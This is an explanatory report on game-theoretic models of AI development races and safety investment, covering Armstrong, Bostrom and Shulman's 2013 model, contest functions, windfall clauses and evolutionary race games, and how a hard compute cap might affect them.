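# Game-theoretic models of safety investment in AI development races, and what a hard limit on compute changes in them

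## What a race model contains and where compute enters

In an AI development race, several companies or states each try to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and safety work takes time or resources that they could have used to go faster. Researchers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The first formal model, *Racing to the precipice*, appeared in 2013, and economists, computer scientists and political scientists have written many more since. They want to know why a developer that fears a disaster might still cut corners on safety, and what would lead it to cut fewer.

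A race model has a set of developers, usually two, which can represent companies, research teams or states. Each developer divides its effort between making its system safe and making it more capable, which brings the finish nearer. Whoever finishes first gets a prize, such as profits or military power. The race may instead end in a disaster that destroys the prize and harms winner and losers alike. The chance of this is the catastrophe probability. Safety work lowers that probability but reduces speed or performance, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

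Papers define the prize and the disaster differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the whole prize to the winner. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much winning matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

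### Why everyone may end up racing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem. All companies would be better off if they all kept up their safety work, yet each expects to gain by cutting its own. A company that cuts safety to go faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens the others', which gives them a reason to cut too. If they all do, their places stay roughly the same but their systems are riskier. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and the paper considers why they do not race to the bottom in the same way. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Buyers of AI systems, by contrast, can hardly judge how safe those systems are, and much of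 the harm would fall on people who bought nothing.

In a simple example, with illustrative numbers made up for this report, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to race. The prize is worth 100, and a disaster reduces each developer's payoff by 100. A racing developer always beats a careful one. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A careful winner never causes a disaster, and a racing winner causes one with probability 10 percent. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's.

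| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, −10 | 35, 35 |

The 80, for instance, is a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 less a 10 percent chance of losing 100.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both developers to race. If both are careful, either can raise its payoff from 50 to 80 by racing, and if both race, a developer that switches to being careful drops from 35 to −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up with 35 when they could have had 50.

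However, this result depends on the 10 percent chance of disaster. Suppose a racing winner causes a disaster with probability 40 percent. Racing against a careful rival now yields 20, less than the 50 from staying careful, so care is the best reply to care. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because mutual racing yields −10 each, while a careful developer facing a racer gives up the prize, still risks the disaster, and gets −40. The game is now a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium in which both developers are careful and a bad one in which both race. With these payoffs, the change happens when the probability of disaster passes 25 percent.

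A developer's best choice then depends on what it believes about its rival. Askell and colleagues say a developer should cooperate if, given the chance that the other side cooperates too, cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting. In the 40 percent example, a developer should be careful once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Trust is therefore one of the five factors that, in their account, favour cooperation. The other four concern payoffs: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain for whoever defects, and a large loss when everybody defects. Cooperation here covers only safety, and the companies can still compete in everything else.

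Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is thus a claim about payoffs, and people dispute it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to advocates of racing and argues that racing is not even in one's own interest, because advocates may overrate the prize and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Askell and colleagues also raise doubts about the race itself. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and sometimes do better than the leader. There may be no finishing line, only a continual effort to stay ahead. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish one another. Cooperation also comes in degrees, and a company may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

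### From effort to a chance of winning

Certain victory for the faster developer is too crude for most purposes. Most models use a contest success function instead, a formula that turns the developers' efforts into chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set out the two families that race models still draw on. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the efforts of two rivals, the ratio form gives the first of them the winning chance

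$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}$$

and the difference form, a logistic curve, gives

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(C_2 - C_1)}}.$$

The positive constants $m$ and $k$ measure how strongly the outcome depends on effort rather than luck. With more than two rivals, each rival's chance of winning is its own term, $C_i^m$ or $e^{kC_i}$, divided by the sum of all rivals' terms.

In the ratio form, only relative effort affects the odds. With $m = 1$ and efforts of 100 and 200, the weaker side wins one time in three, and this doesn't change if both sides halve their effort. In the difference form, the odds depend on the size of the gap. With $k = 0.02$, the same efforts give the weaker side about a 12 percent chance, and halving both raises it to about 27 percent because the gap shrinks from 100 to 50. (These figures are this reference's own arithmetic.) So anything that scales both efforts by the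 same factor changes the odds only in the difference form.

Hirshleifer stressed that the two forms treat a side that makes no effort differently. Under the ratio form, that side is certain to lose if its opponent makes any effort. If neither side makes an effort, the smallest effort raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so peace can never be an equilibrium. Under the difference form, the idle side keeps some chance of winning, and peace can hold if $k$ is low enough relative to the prize. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, show that luck that multiplies effort produces the ratio form and luck that adds to effort produces the difference form, under suitable assumptions about its distribution. Either kind of luck is conceivable in AI research, and model builders have used both forms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the logistic curve and divides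 the leader's advantage by a measure of technological uncertainty, so more uncertainty brings the odds closer to even. The compute model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the ratio form.

### Whose system can cause the disaster

Jensen and colleagues also separate two ways of adding up the risk. Let $a_i$ be the probability that developer $i$'s system causes no disaster, and $q_i$ its chance of winning. If every developer can cause the disaster, independently of the rest, the race ends safely with probability

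$$\sigma = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_n.$$

If only the winner can cause it, the probability is

$$\sigma = q_1a_1 + q_2a_2 + \dots + q_na_n.$$

If three developers' systems are each 90 percent safe, the product of their safety levels is about 73 percent, while the average over possible winners is 90 percent. The average assumes that only the winner's safety matters, which is reasonable if the first very powerful system determines what happens afterwards. The product is the better measure if systems can do harm during training or testing, whatever their place in the race.

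Incentives also differ. When only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a developer's safety work helps only if that developer wins, so falling behind means leaving the outcome to a rival. When every system can cause one, a developer's safety work reduces the risk even if it loses. The earlier example, again this reference's own illustration, shows that this difference can change a developer's best choice. It assumed that only the winner was dangerous, and at a 40 percent risk racing was the best reply to racing. If each racing developer instead carries its own 40 percent risk, two racers bring about a disaster with probability 64 percent and expect −46 each, while a developer that stays careful against a racer expects −40. Care is then the best choice even against a rival that races, and with these payoffs this holds for any risk above one third.

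Models that follow a race through time replace the single probability of disaster with a hazard, the risk of disaster per unit of time at each moment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard is positive whenever the more advanced of the two firms has moved beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it grows with the gap. A firm that speeds up therefore puts its rival's profits at risk as well as its own. The risk to the rival is an externality, a cost that the firm causes but has no reason to take into account.

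### Compute as the shared input

Many recent models replace abstract "effort" with compute, the computing work that a developer can do in a period with its chips and the electricity to run them. Jensen and colleagues chose compute as their single input partly for simplicity. They also argued that it drives progress in deep learning to an unusual degree, and that a developer can respond more easily to a change in the price of compute than to a change in researchers' wages. In their model, performance grows as a power of the compute used, so the ratio-form contest becomes a contest in compute.

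Compute suits a model of divided effort because the same chips can do different jobs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides compute among serving paying customers, capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, and safety research. The shares add up to one, so a larger safety share has to come out of the others. Gan cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool".

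Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose in the filing what it spends on safety research. However, it said in a blog post that safety took 6 percent of its research and development compute in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, for aligning superintelligent systems.

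One week at one company is weak evidence, and the categories overlap. Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Gan notes, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart. Chips also differ in which jobs they do well, and according to the same filing, Anthropic may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Safety work also needs skilled researchers, and a model with compute as its only input leaves them out.

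### Three ways compute can be limited

Models differ in where compute comes from, and three supply conditions cover the cases that matter here. $X_i$ denotes developer $i$'s total compute.

- **Free purchase at a price.** Each developer buys as much as it likes and pays $r$ per unit, as in the model of Jensen and colleagues. More safety work need not mean less capability work, because the developer can buy extra chips for it.
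- **A cap on each developer.** $X_i$ cannot exceed a fixed amount $\bar X_i$, whatever the developer would pay. Extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or from customers.
- **A cap on the industry's total.** The sum of all the $X_i$ cannot exceed $\bar X$, but developers can still bid against each other for shares of it. A unit that one developer gives up may go to a rival, unless a rule prevents that.

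Either kind of cap is a hard compute cap if no amount of money can raise it during the race. The purchase price then no longer measures what compute is worth to a developer, so economists use the shadow price, which is the value to the user of one more unit of the capped resource.

Electricity is the most likely source of such a cap. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and finds that a year's delay costs a US operator more than a doubling of its electricity price would, so companies should be willing to pay at least double for electricity to open a year sooner. But paying more can't remove all the delays. In 2024, new US power projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, and then another 35 months to begin operating. Large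 transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America. Many operators therefore burn gas on site, which can save a year or more, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

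All of this describes a supply of compute that still grows, but slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large US project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, though OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13. More efficient chips also get more computing out of the same electricity. Whether a hard cap is a fair approximation depends on how long the race lasts compared with these waits. A developer that decides today to expand can add little within a year, though data centres already under construction will keep opening. Gan's scenario lasts 18 months at full speed, and compute doubles every six, so a fixed total is an extreme case rather than a forecast. A cap is more plausible for a single developer. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and says that customer demand has consistently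 exceeded its compute.

Under any of the three supply conditions, a developer can act alone or together with its rivals. Unilateral restraint means that one developer moves compute from capability to safety, or slows down, while its rivals remain unrestricted. A common rule sets one allocation or pace for all developers, by agreement or by enforcement. Companies treat the two differently. Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its development of stronger models, yet Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a refusal to do so on its own. If compute cannot grow, does a developer lose more ground by restraining itself alone, and does a rule that binds all developers become more valuable?

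## Racing to the precipice: the 2013 model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the oldest formal race model, which is also one of the simplest. They assumed that the first true AI would be so powerful that every developer would badly want to finish first, and asked how much safety each would give up to do so. Their most surprising result, that developers create more danger when they know more about one another's abilities, is still disputed.

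### The set-up

The model has $n$ developers. Each has a capability $c$, meaning its ability to build AI, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the developer with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

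A developer receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$, which ranges from 0 to 1, enmity. A developer doesn't mind who wins when $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$. The report leaves out values above 1, at which a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

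Capabilities are random and independent, and every value between 0 and $\mu$ is equally likely. The size of $\mu$ determines how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A developer that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If $\mu$ is 10, two developers' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so one point seldom changes the winner. If $\mu$ is 0.5, capabilities differ by at most half a point, so even the least capable developer can beat a careful, more capable one by dropping its precautions.

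### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, with different assumptions about what developers know.

In the no-information case, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. "Racing to the precipice" defends this assumption as close to the state of AI research at the time, in which organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Since all developers are in the same position, they choose the same $s$ in equilibrium, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

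Suppose one developer now lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. It overtakes any rival that was ahead by less than $\varepsilon$, which raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, however many rivals there are. Winning gives it $s$, while a rival's victory would have given it $(1-e)s$, so each extra chance of winning is worth $es$. Against this, the developer might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

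$$\varepsilon\,\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

This holds when $\mu$ is below $en$. For larger $\mu$, every developer chooses complete safety. The catastrophe probability is $1 - s$.

In the private-information case, each developer knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals'. It wins if all $n-1$ rivals are weaker, which has probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. A weak developer therefore has little to lose by being reckless, because it would rarely have won anyway. Stronger developers give up part of their advantage for safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut in precautions overtakes more rivals than it would in the no-information case. Setting gain equal to loss again gives

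$$e(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,(1 - s'(x)), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu n}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \quad \text{if } \mu < en - e + 1, \qquad \frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap $\Delta$ between the two strongest developers matters. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by going just below $s - \Delta$. It would then expect about $s - \Delta$, compared with $(1-e)s$ if it lets the leader win. Challenging the leader doesn't pay as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$. The leader therefore chooses exactly $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if the gap is at least $e$. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of

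$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \quad \text{if } \mu < e, \qquad 1 - \frac{\mu^{n+1} - (\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

If two developers have no information about capabilities, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1.5$, both choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25 percent. With private information, each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger developer has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. With public information, the leader's safety equals the capability gap, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap is 0.5, but gaps above 1 add no safety, so the risk is slightly higher, at about 52 percent.

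The table changes one number at a time. The percentages are this reference's own arithmetic from the 2013 formulas.

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1.5$ | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity lowered to 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five developers | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| $\mu$ raised to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| $\mu$ lowered to 0.75 | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |

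### Enmity, numbers and information

Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the developers know, because losing to a rival is then less bad for them. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They think $\mu$ is harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

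Adding developers usually raises the risk. It always does so with no information or public information, but with private information the effect depends on $\mu$. By this reference's own arithmetic, going from two developers to five at $e = 0.5$ raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent when $\mu = 2$, but lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 percent when $\mu = 5$. With private information, a developer knows only its own capability and takes full precautions once that capability reaches $en - e + 1$. Only weaker developers skimp on precautions, and a weak developer is less likely to win against more competitors. But the threshold also rises with the number of developers, from 1.5 to 3 in this example, and this outweighs the first effect when $\mu$ is small. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful step, and that splitting them up would help only in very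 specific situations.

The result about information attracted the most attention. Developers are always safest when none of them has any information about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues call a "curse of too much information". Whether private or public information is worse depends on the model's other parameters. Public information is never safer than private information at maximum enmity, but it is slightly safer in the table's results for an enmity of 0.5.

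When $\mu$ is large, public information is clearly worse. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all $n$ developers to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$. With public information, even two very capable developers will both abandon their precautions if they know they are level. A dangerous race therefore needs only a runner-up close behind the leader, and the probability of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu$.

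Based on this, Armstrong and colleagues cautiously advise encouraging sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy where capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) say these lessons apply only if the results hold in more realistic models.

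### When public knowledge makes a race safer

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with the logistic contest function. They call the function's constant decisiveness and write it as $m$, which is the $k$ of the previous section. The 2013 model is the case in which $m$ is infinite.

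With two states, enmity of 0.9 and $\mu = 1.44$, they find that public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The outcome of a race at $m = 6$ is still far from random. By this reference's arithmetic, a lead of 0.1 points wins about 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 points about 95 percent. So a moderate amount of luck is enough to make public information safer than private information.

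Luck has two opposite effects on risk. It adds risk because the weaker state, which tends to be less careful, wins more often. But it also makes cutting corners less useful, so states take more precautions. With public information, most of the danger comes from close races, where the incentive to cut corners falls quickly as luck grows. With private information, a state never learns whether the race is close, and a weak one keeps taking risks. When luck decides almost everything, all states choose complete safety, whatever they know. Without luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent in both information cases for these values of $e$ and $\mu$, by this reference's own calculation. The extra danger from public information at high $m$ must therefore fade again as luck disappears, but for larger $\mu$ it does not, as the table's row for $\mu = 4$ shows.

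Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cold-war history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of a huge output of Soviet missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public knowledge might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik had the opposite effect. The American satellite programme had low priority until this public Soviet success showed how close the rival was. These cases help explain the mechanism but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one episode for each combination of gap and information. The missile case also shows a fast build-up but gives no evidence that anyone cut safety.

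For AI, the answer depends on $m$, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect $m$ to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and developers know how their resources translate into progress. AI would fit that description if it is built mainly by scaling up known methods, but not if it still needs new ideas. A one-shot model also can't include the argument for openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where hiding new capabilities for a time makes it harder for firms to sustain a slow pace together.

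### Sharing the prize

Enmity in the 2013 model is simply given, but a contract could change it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model, under which the winner donates a share $\tau$ of its prize to good causes. How well this works depends on how much developers like those causes. Bova and colleagues measure this by a "donation enmity", written $d$ here, which is 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Developers then behave as if their enmity were

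$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

If the winner gives everything away, effective enmity is zero. Nobody gains by beating anyone else, and all developers choose complete safety.

Bova and colleagues consider two developers with $\mu = 2$, $e = 0.5$ and public information during the race. Without the clause, the risk of disaster is 23 percent and each developer's expected payoff is 0.58. With a full pledge, the risk is zero and each expects $1 - d$. Both therefore do better by signing as long as $d$ is no higher than about 0.4, even though the winner keeps nothing. Developers gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, because there is more risk to remove.

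A developer that already knows it is ahead may also want a clause. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and $d$ is 0.4. If all developers pledge 62.5 percent of the prize, the runner-up has no reason to challenge a completely safe leader. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, by this report's calculation from the paper's formulas. This makes early pledges more credible, since developers usually would not want to cancel them after learning who is ahead.

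The formulas leave out practical difficulties. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They also assume that the winner can give away parts of the prize, which is plausible for profits but much less so for a military advantage. The large gains depend on safety responding very strongly to enmity, as it does in the 2013 model, and this response would be weaker in a race with more luck.

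### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission for a question about compute is that safety doesn't use up limited resources. Each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one point, whatever its capability. A developer with a capability of 0.1 can choose complete safety as freely as one with a capability of 1.4, although its score then falls below zero. Real developers with few researchers and chips may find it harder to spare them for safety work. The model leaves this out, so it can't show whether scarce compute makes it harder to invest in safety.

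Capability is also fixed from the start. Developers can't hire, invest or buy chips to improve their position, as they can in models where compute has a price. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption, arguing that technology races between states are usually too short for military budgets to grow much. They accept that some states might stay out if taking part had a cost.

The model also leaves out time. Each developer chooses its safety level once, so it cannot become more careful after a near miss or slow down when a rival does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers might reach the equilibrium gradually, each lowering its safety in response to the others. But the equations describe only the end point, and developers who can see each other's changes might also find ways to stop lowering their safety.

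Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's safety counts, making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. In the no-information example above, equal weights would halve each developer's safety level to 0.375 and raise the risk from 25 to 62.5 percent (this reference's own calculation from their formula, with luck removed). A winning developer now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, but they slow it down as much as before. The opposite happened in the earlier example of careful and racing developers, where care became more attractive once every developer could cause a disaster. Each racer there added a separate risk, whereas the weighted average divides responsibility for one risk between the two developers.

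### Equal compute and close races

The model does not include compute, but it allows one inference about a hard compute cap, which is this reference's own and does not appear in the papers above. If compute accounts for much of a developer's capability and every developer is held to the same amount, the strongest developers lose their advantage in chips and capabilities move closer together. In the model this acts like a lower $\mu$, which Bova and colleagues also read as developers being closer in capability and under more pressure to cut safety.

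With two developers and $e = 1$, a cap that halves $\mu$ from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the risk from 25 to 62.5 percent with no information, from 50 to 75 percent with private information, and from 52 to 75 percent with public information. A literal ceiling differs slightly from a smaller $\mu$, because every developer above the ceiling would end up exactly at it. But in the public-information case, a ceiling of 0.75 on capabilities that would otherwise range up to 1.5 also gives a risk of 75 percent.

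The danger comes from the narrower spread in capability. Taking the same amount of capability away from every developer would leave the gaps between them, and therefore the risk in the model, unchanged. A cap that binds only the weaker developer would widen the gap and reduce the risk. The effect of a cap on the industry's total compute would depend on how that total is divided. Differences in talent and methods would remain after any cap on compute, so halving $\mu$ is probably an extreme case.

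Other models only partly support the inference that closer races are more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In it, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader holds back from using the risky technology unless it catches up, so the danger comes from catching up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Equal compute might therefore make a race between bitter rivals safer, the opposite of what the 2013 formulas imply.

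## Safe or unsafe in every round: the repeated race game and its tests on people and language models

In the 2013 model, developers choose a safety level only once. Real developers choose repeatedly, see some of what their rivals do, and earn money from products during the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a game with these features in *To regulate or not*. Several later papers extend it, and two papers from 2026 report how people and language models played it.

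### The game

Two developers each need $W$ development steps to reach a prize $B$, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI. In every round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs $c$ and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward $s$ steps, where $s$ is greater than 1, so a developer that always plays UNSAFE needs only $W/s$ rounds. The first to finish takes $B$, and developers who finish together split it. In each round they also share a benefit $b$ from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. A developer's payoff from one round is therefore:

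| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | $b/2 - c$ | $b/(s+1) - c$ |
| **UNSAFE** | $sb/(s+1)$ | $b/2$ |

With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, the payoffs are 1 and 0.6 in the top row and 2.4 and 2 in the bottom row. UNSAFE gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two unsafe developers even earn more in the round than two safe ones.

The risk of disaster depends on how often a developer plays UNSAFE over the whole race. A developer that plays UNSAFE in every round loses everything it has earned with probability $p_r$, and one that does so in half the rounds loses everything with probability $p_r/2$. The model also includes a simple form of monitoring, in which others discover an unsafe developer with probability $p_{fo}$ in each round, and a developer that is discovered earns nothing for that round.

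Han and colleagues compare three strategies for a developer: always playing SAFE, always playing UNSAFE, and a conditional strategy of playing SAFE in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

The models described so far assume that developers work out their best replies. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory instead, which assumes only that people copy what works. Their simulated population has 100 developers, who race in pairs. From time to time a developer with average payoff $f_A$ looks at another with payoff $f_B$ and adopts its strategy with probability

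$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At $\beta = 0$, both options are equally likely. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, which keeps the population from getting stuck on one strategy. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails. This is a reasonable model of how habits spread through an industry with many firms and many races. It fits less well if a handful of companies run one decisive race, because there are no earlier winners to learn from.

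### Two thresholds in short races

Han and colleagues call a race early, or short, when the prize per round, $B/W$, is much larger than $b$. The round payoffs then hardly matter. Measured in units of $B/W$, a developer's average payoff per round is roughly:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| **Always UNSAFE** | $(1-p_r)s$ | $(1-p_r)s/2$ |

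Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $1/2 > (1-p_r)s/2$, which means

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Whether safe play spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, a strategy is more likely to displace another than the reverse if it earns more against an even mixture of the two. Game theorists call it risk-dominant. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition $1/2 > (1-p_r)(s + s/2)$, or

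$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

For $s = 1.5$ the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below a risk of 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe play spreads and is better for developers as a group. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe play spreads and is better for the group. Between the two is the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads even though all developers would do better if everyone were safe. At a risk of 0.6, for instance, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 0.6 and the safe one gets nothing.

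The dilemma zone contains both games from the earlier example of careful and racing developers. By this reference's own calculation, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 0.67 and a stag hunt above that. Between 0.67 and 0.78, no player would gain by switching to unsafe play when everyone else is safe, but a mixed population still tends to drift towards unsafe play.

Developers in this race can't sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, though players in many other repeated games can. An unsafe developer gains half a step on a conditional one in the first round. The conditional developer then switches to UNSAFE too but never makes up the half step, so its rival takes the whole prize.

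More competitors make the dilemma worse. With $N$ developers, the upper threshold becomes $1 - 1/(N H_N s)$, where $H_N = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. For five developers and $s = 1.5$, the upper threshold is 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then beats all the safe ones.

Neither threshold depends on monitoring, because a developer caught being unsafe loses only one round's benefit, which is tiny compared with the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster takes some or all of the safe rival's earnings too. The thresholds stayed the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has earned little. This would not hold for a catastrophe that harms the loser by more than the value of its earnings.

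In the innovation zone, where risk is low, two unsafe developers come out ahead of two safe ones, although each pair shares the same prize. This is because Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, and the unsafe pair finishes in two thirds of the time. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, two safe developers would do better in a short race at practically any risk. The model's "social welfare" is the developers' average payoff and leaves out harm to the public, so society should not necessarily welcome unsafe work in the innovation zone.

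### Why long races reverse the problem

When $W$ is very large, the prize is too far away to matter and developers care about their income in each round. With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and no monitoring, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn $2(1-p_r)$, so safety is better for the group only if the risk $p_r$ is above 0.5.

But safe play now spreads more easily. A half-step lead brings almost no benefit, so a conditional developer loses a little in the first round and then matches its unsafe rival. Under Han and colleagues' formulas, the conditional strategy is risk-dominant against constant unsafe play once the risk passes 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore play more safely than is most profitable for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in long races with risk in this range.

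That conclusion depends partly on a questionable assumption in their payoff table, that a conditional developer runs no risk of disaster even after it has switched to UNSAFE for the rest of the race. By this reference's own calculation, if it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the mismatch would disappear. A mismatch remains when monitoring is strong. If others discover unsafe play half the time, always playing SAFE is risk-dominant at any level of risk, though the group would earn more from unsafe play at risks below one third. Here too, the advice to take more risks is based only on developers' earnings.

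### Sanctions, rewards and unequal networks

Since losing one round's income doesn't deter anyone in a short race, a penalty has to affect developers' progress in the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe developers slow unsafe ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Imposing this sanction also slows the safe developer.

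Suppose a sanction takes the same amount of speed from the sanctioning developer and the unsafe one, enough to stop the unsafe one completely. Neither then wins the prize when they meet. Each type can win only against its own kind, so the type whose members do better among themselves spreads. Sanctioning developers do better among themselves when $p_r > 1 - 1/s$, so the whole dilemma zone disappears. However, a sanction this strong also stops the developer who imposes it, and a company in a close race may not be willing to accept that. Sanctions can also do harm by slowing development where taking risks would have been beneficial, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

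They also study rewards, where safe developers help other safe developers go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In several scenarios, rewards led to both safe choices and faster development, without over-regulation.

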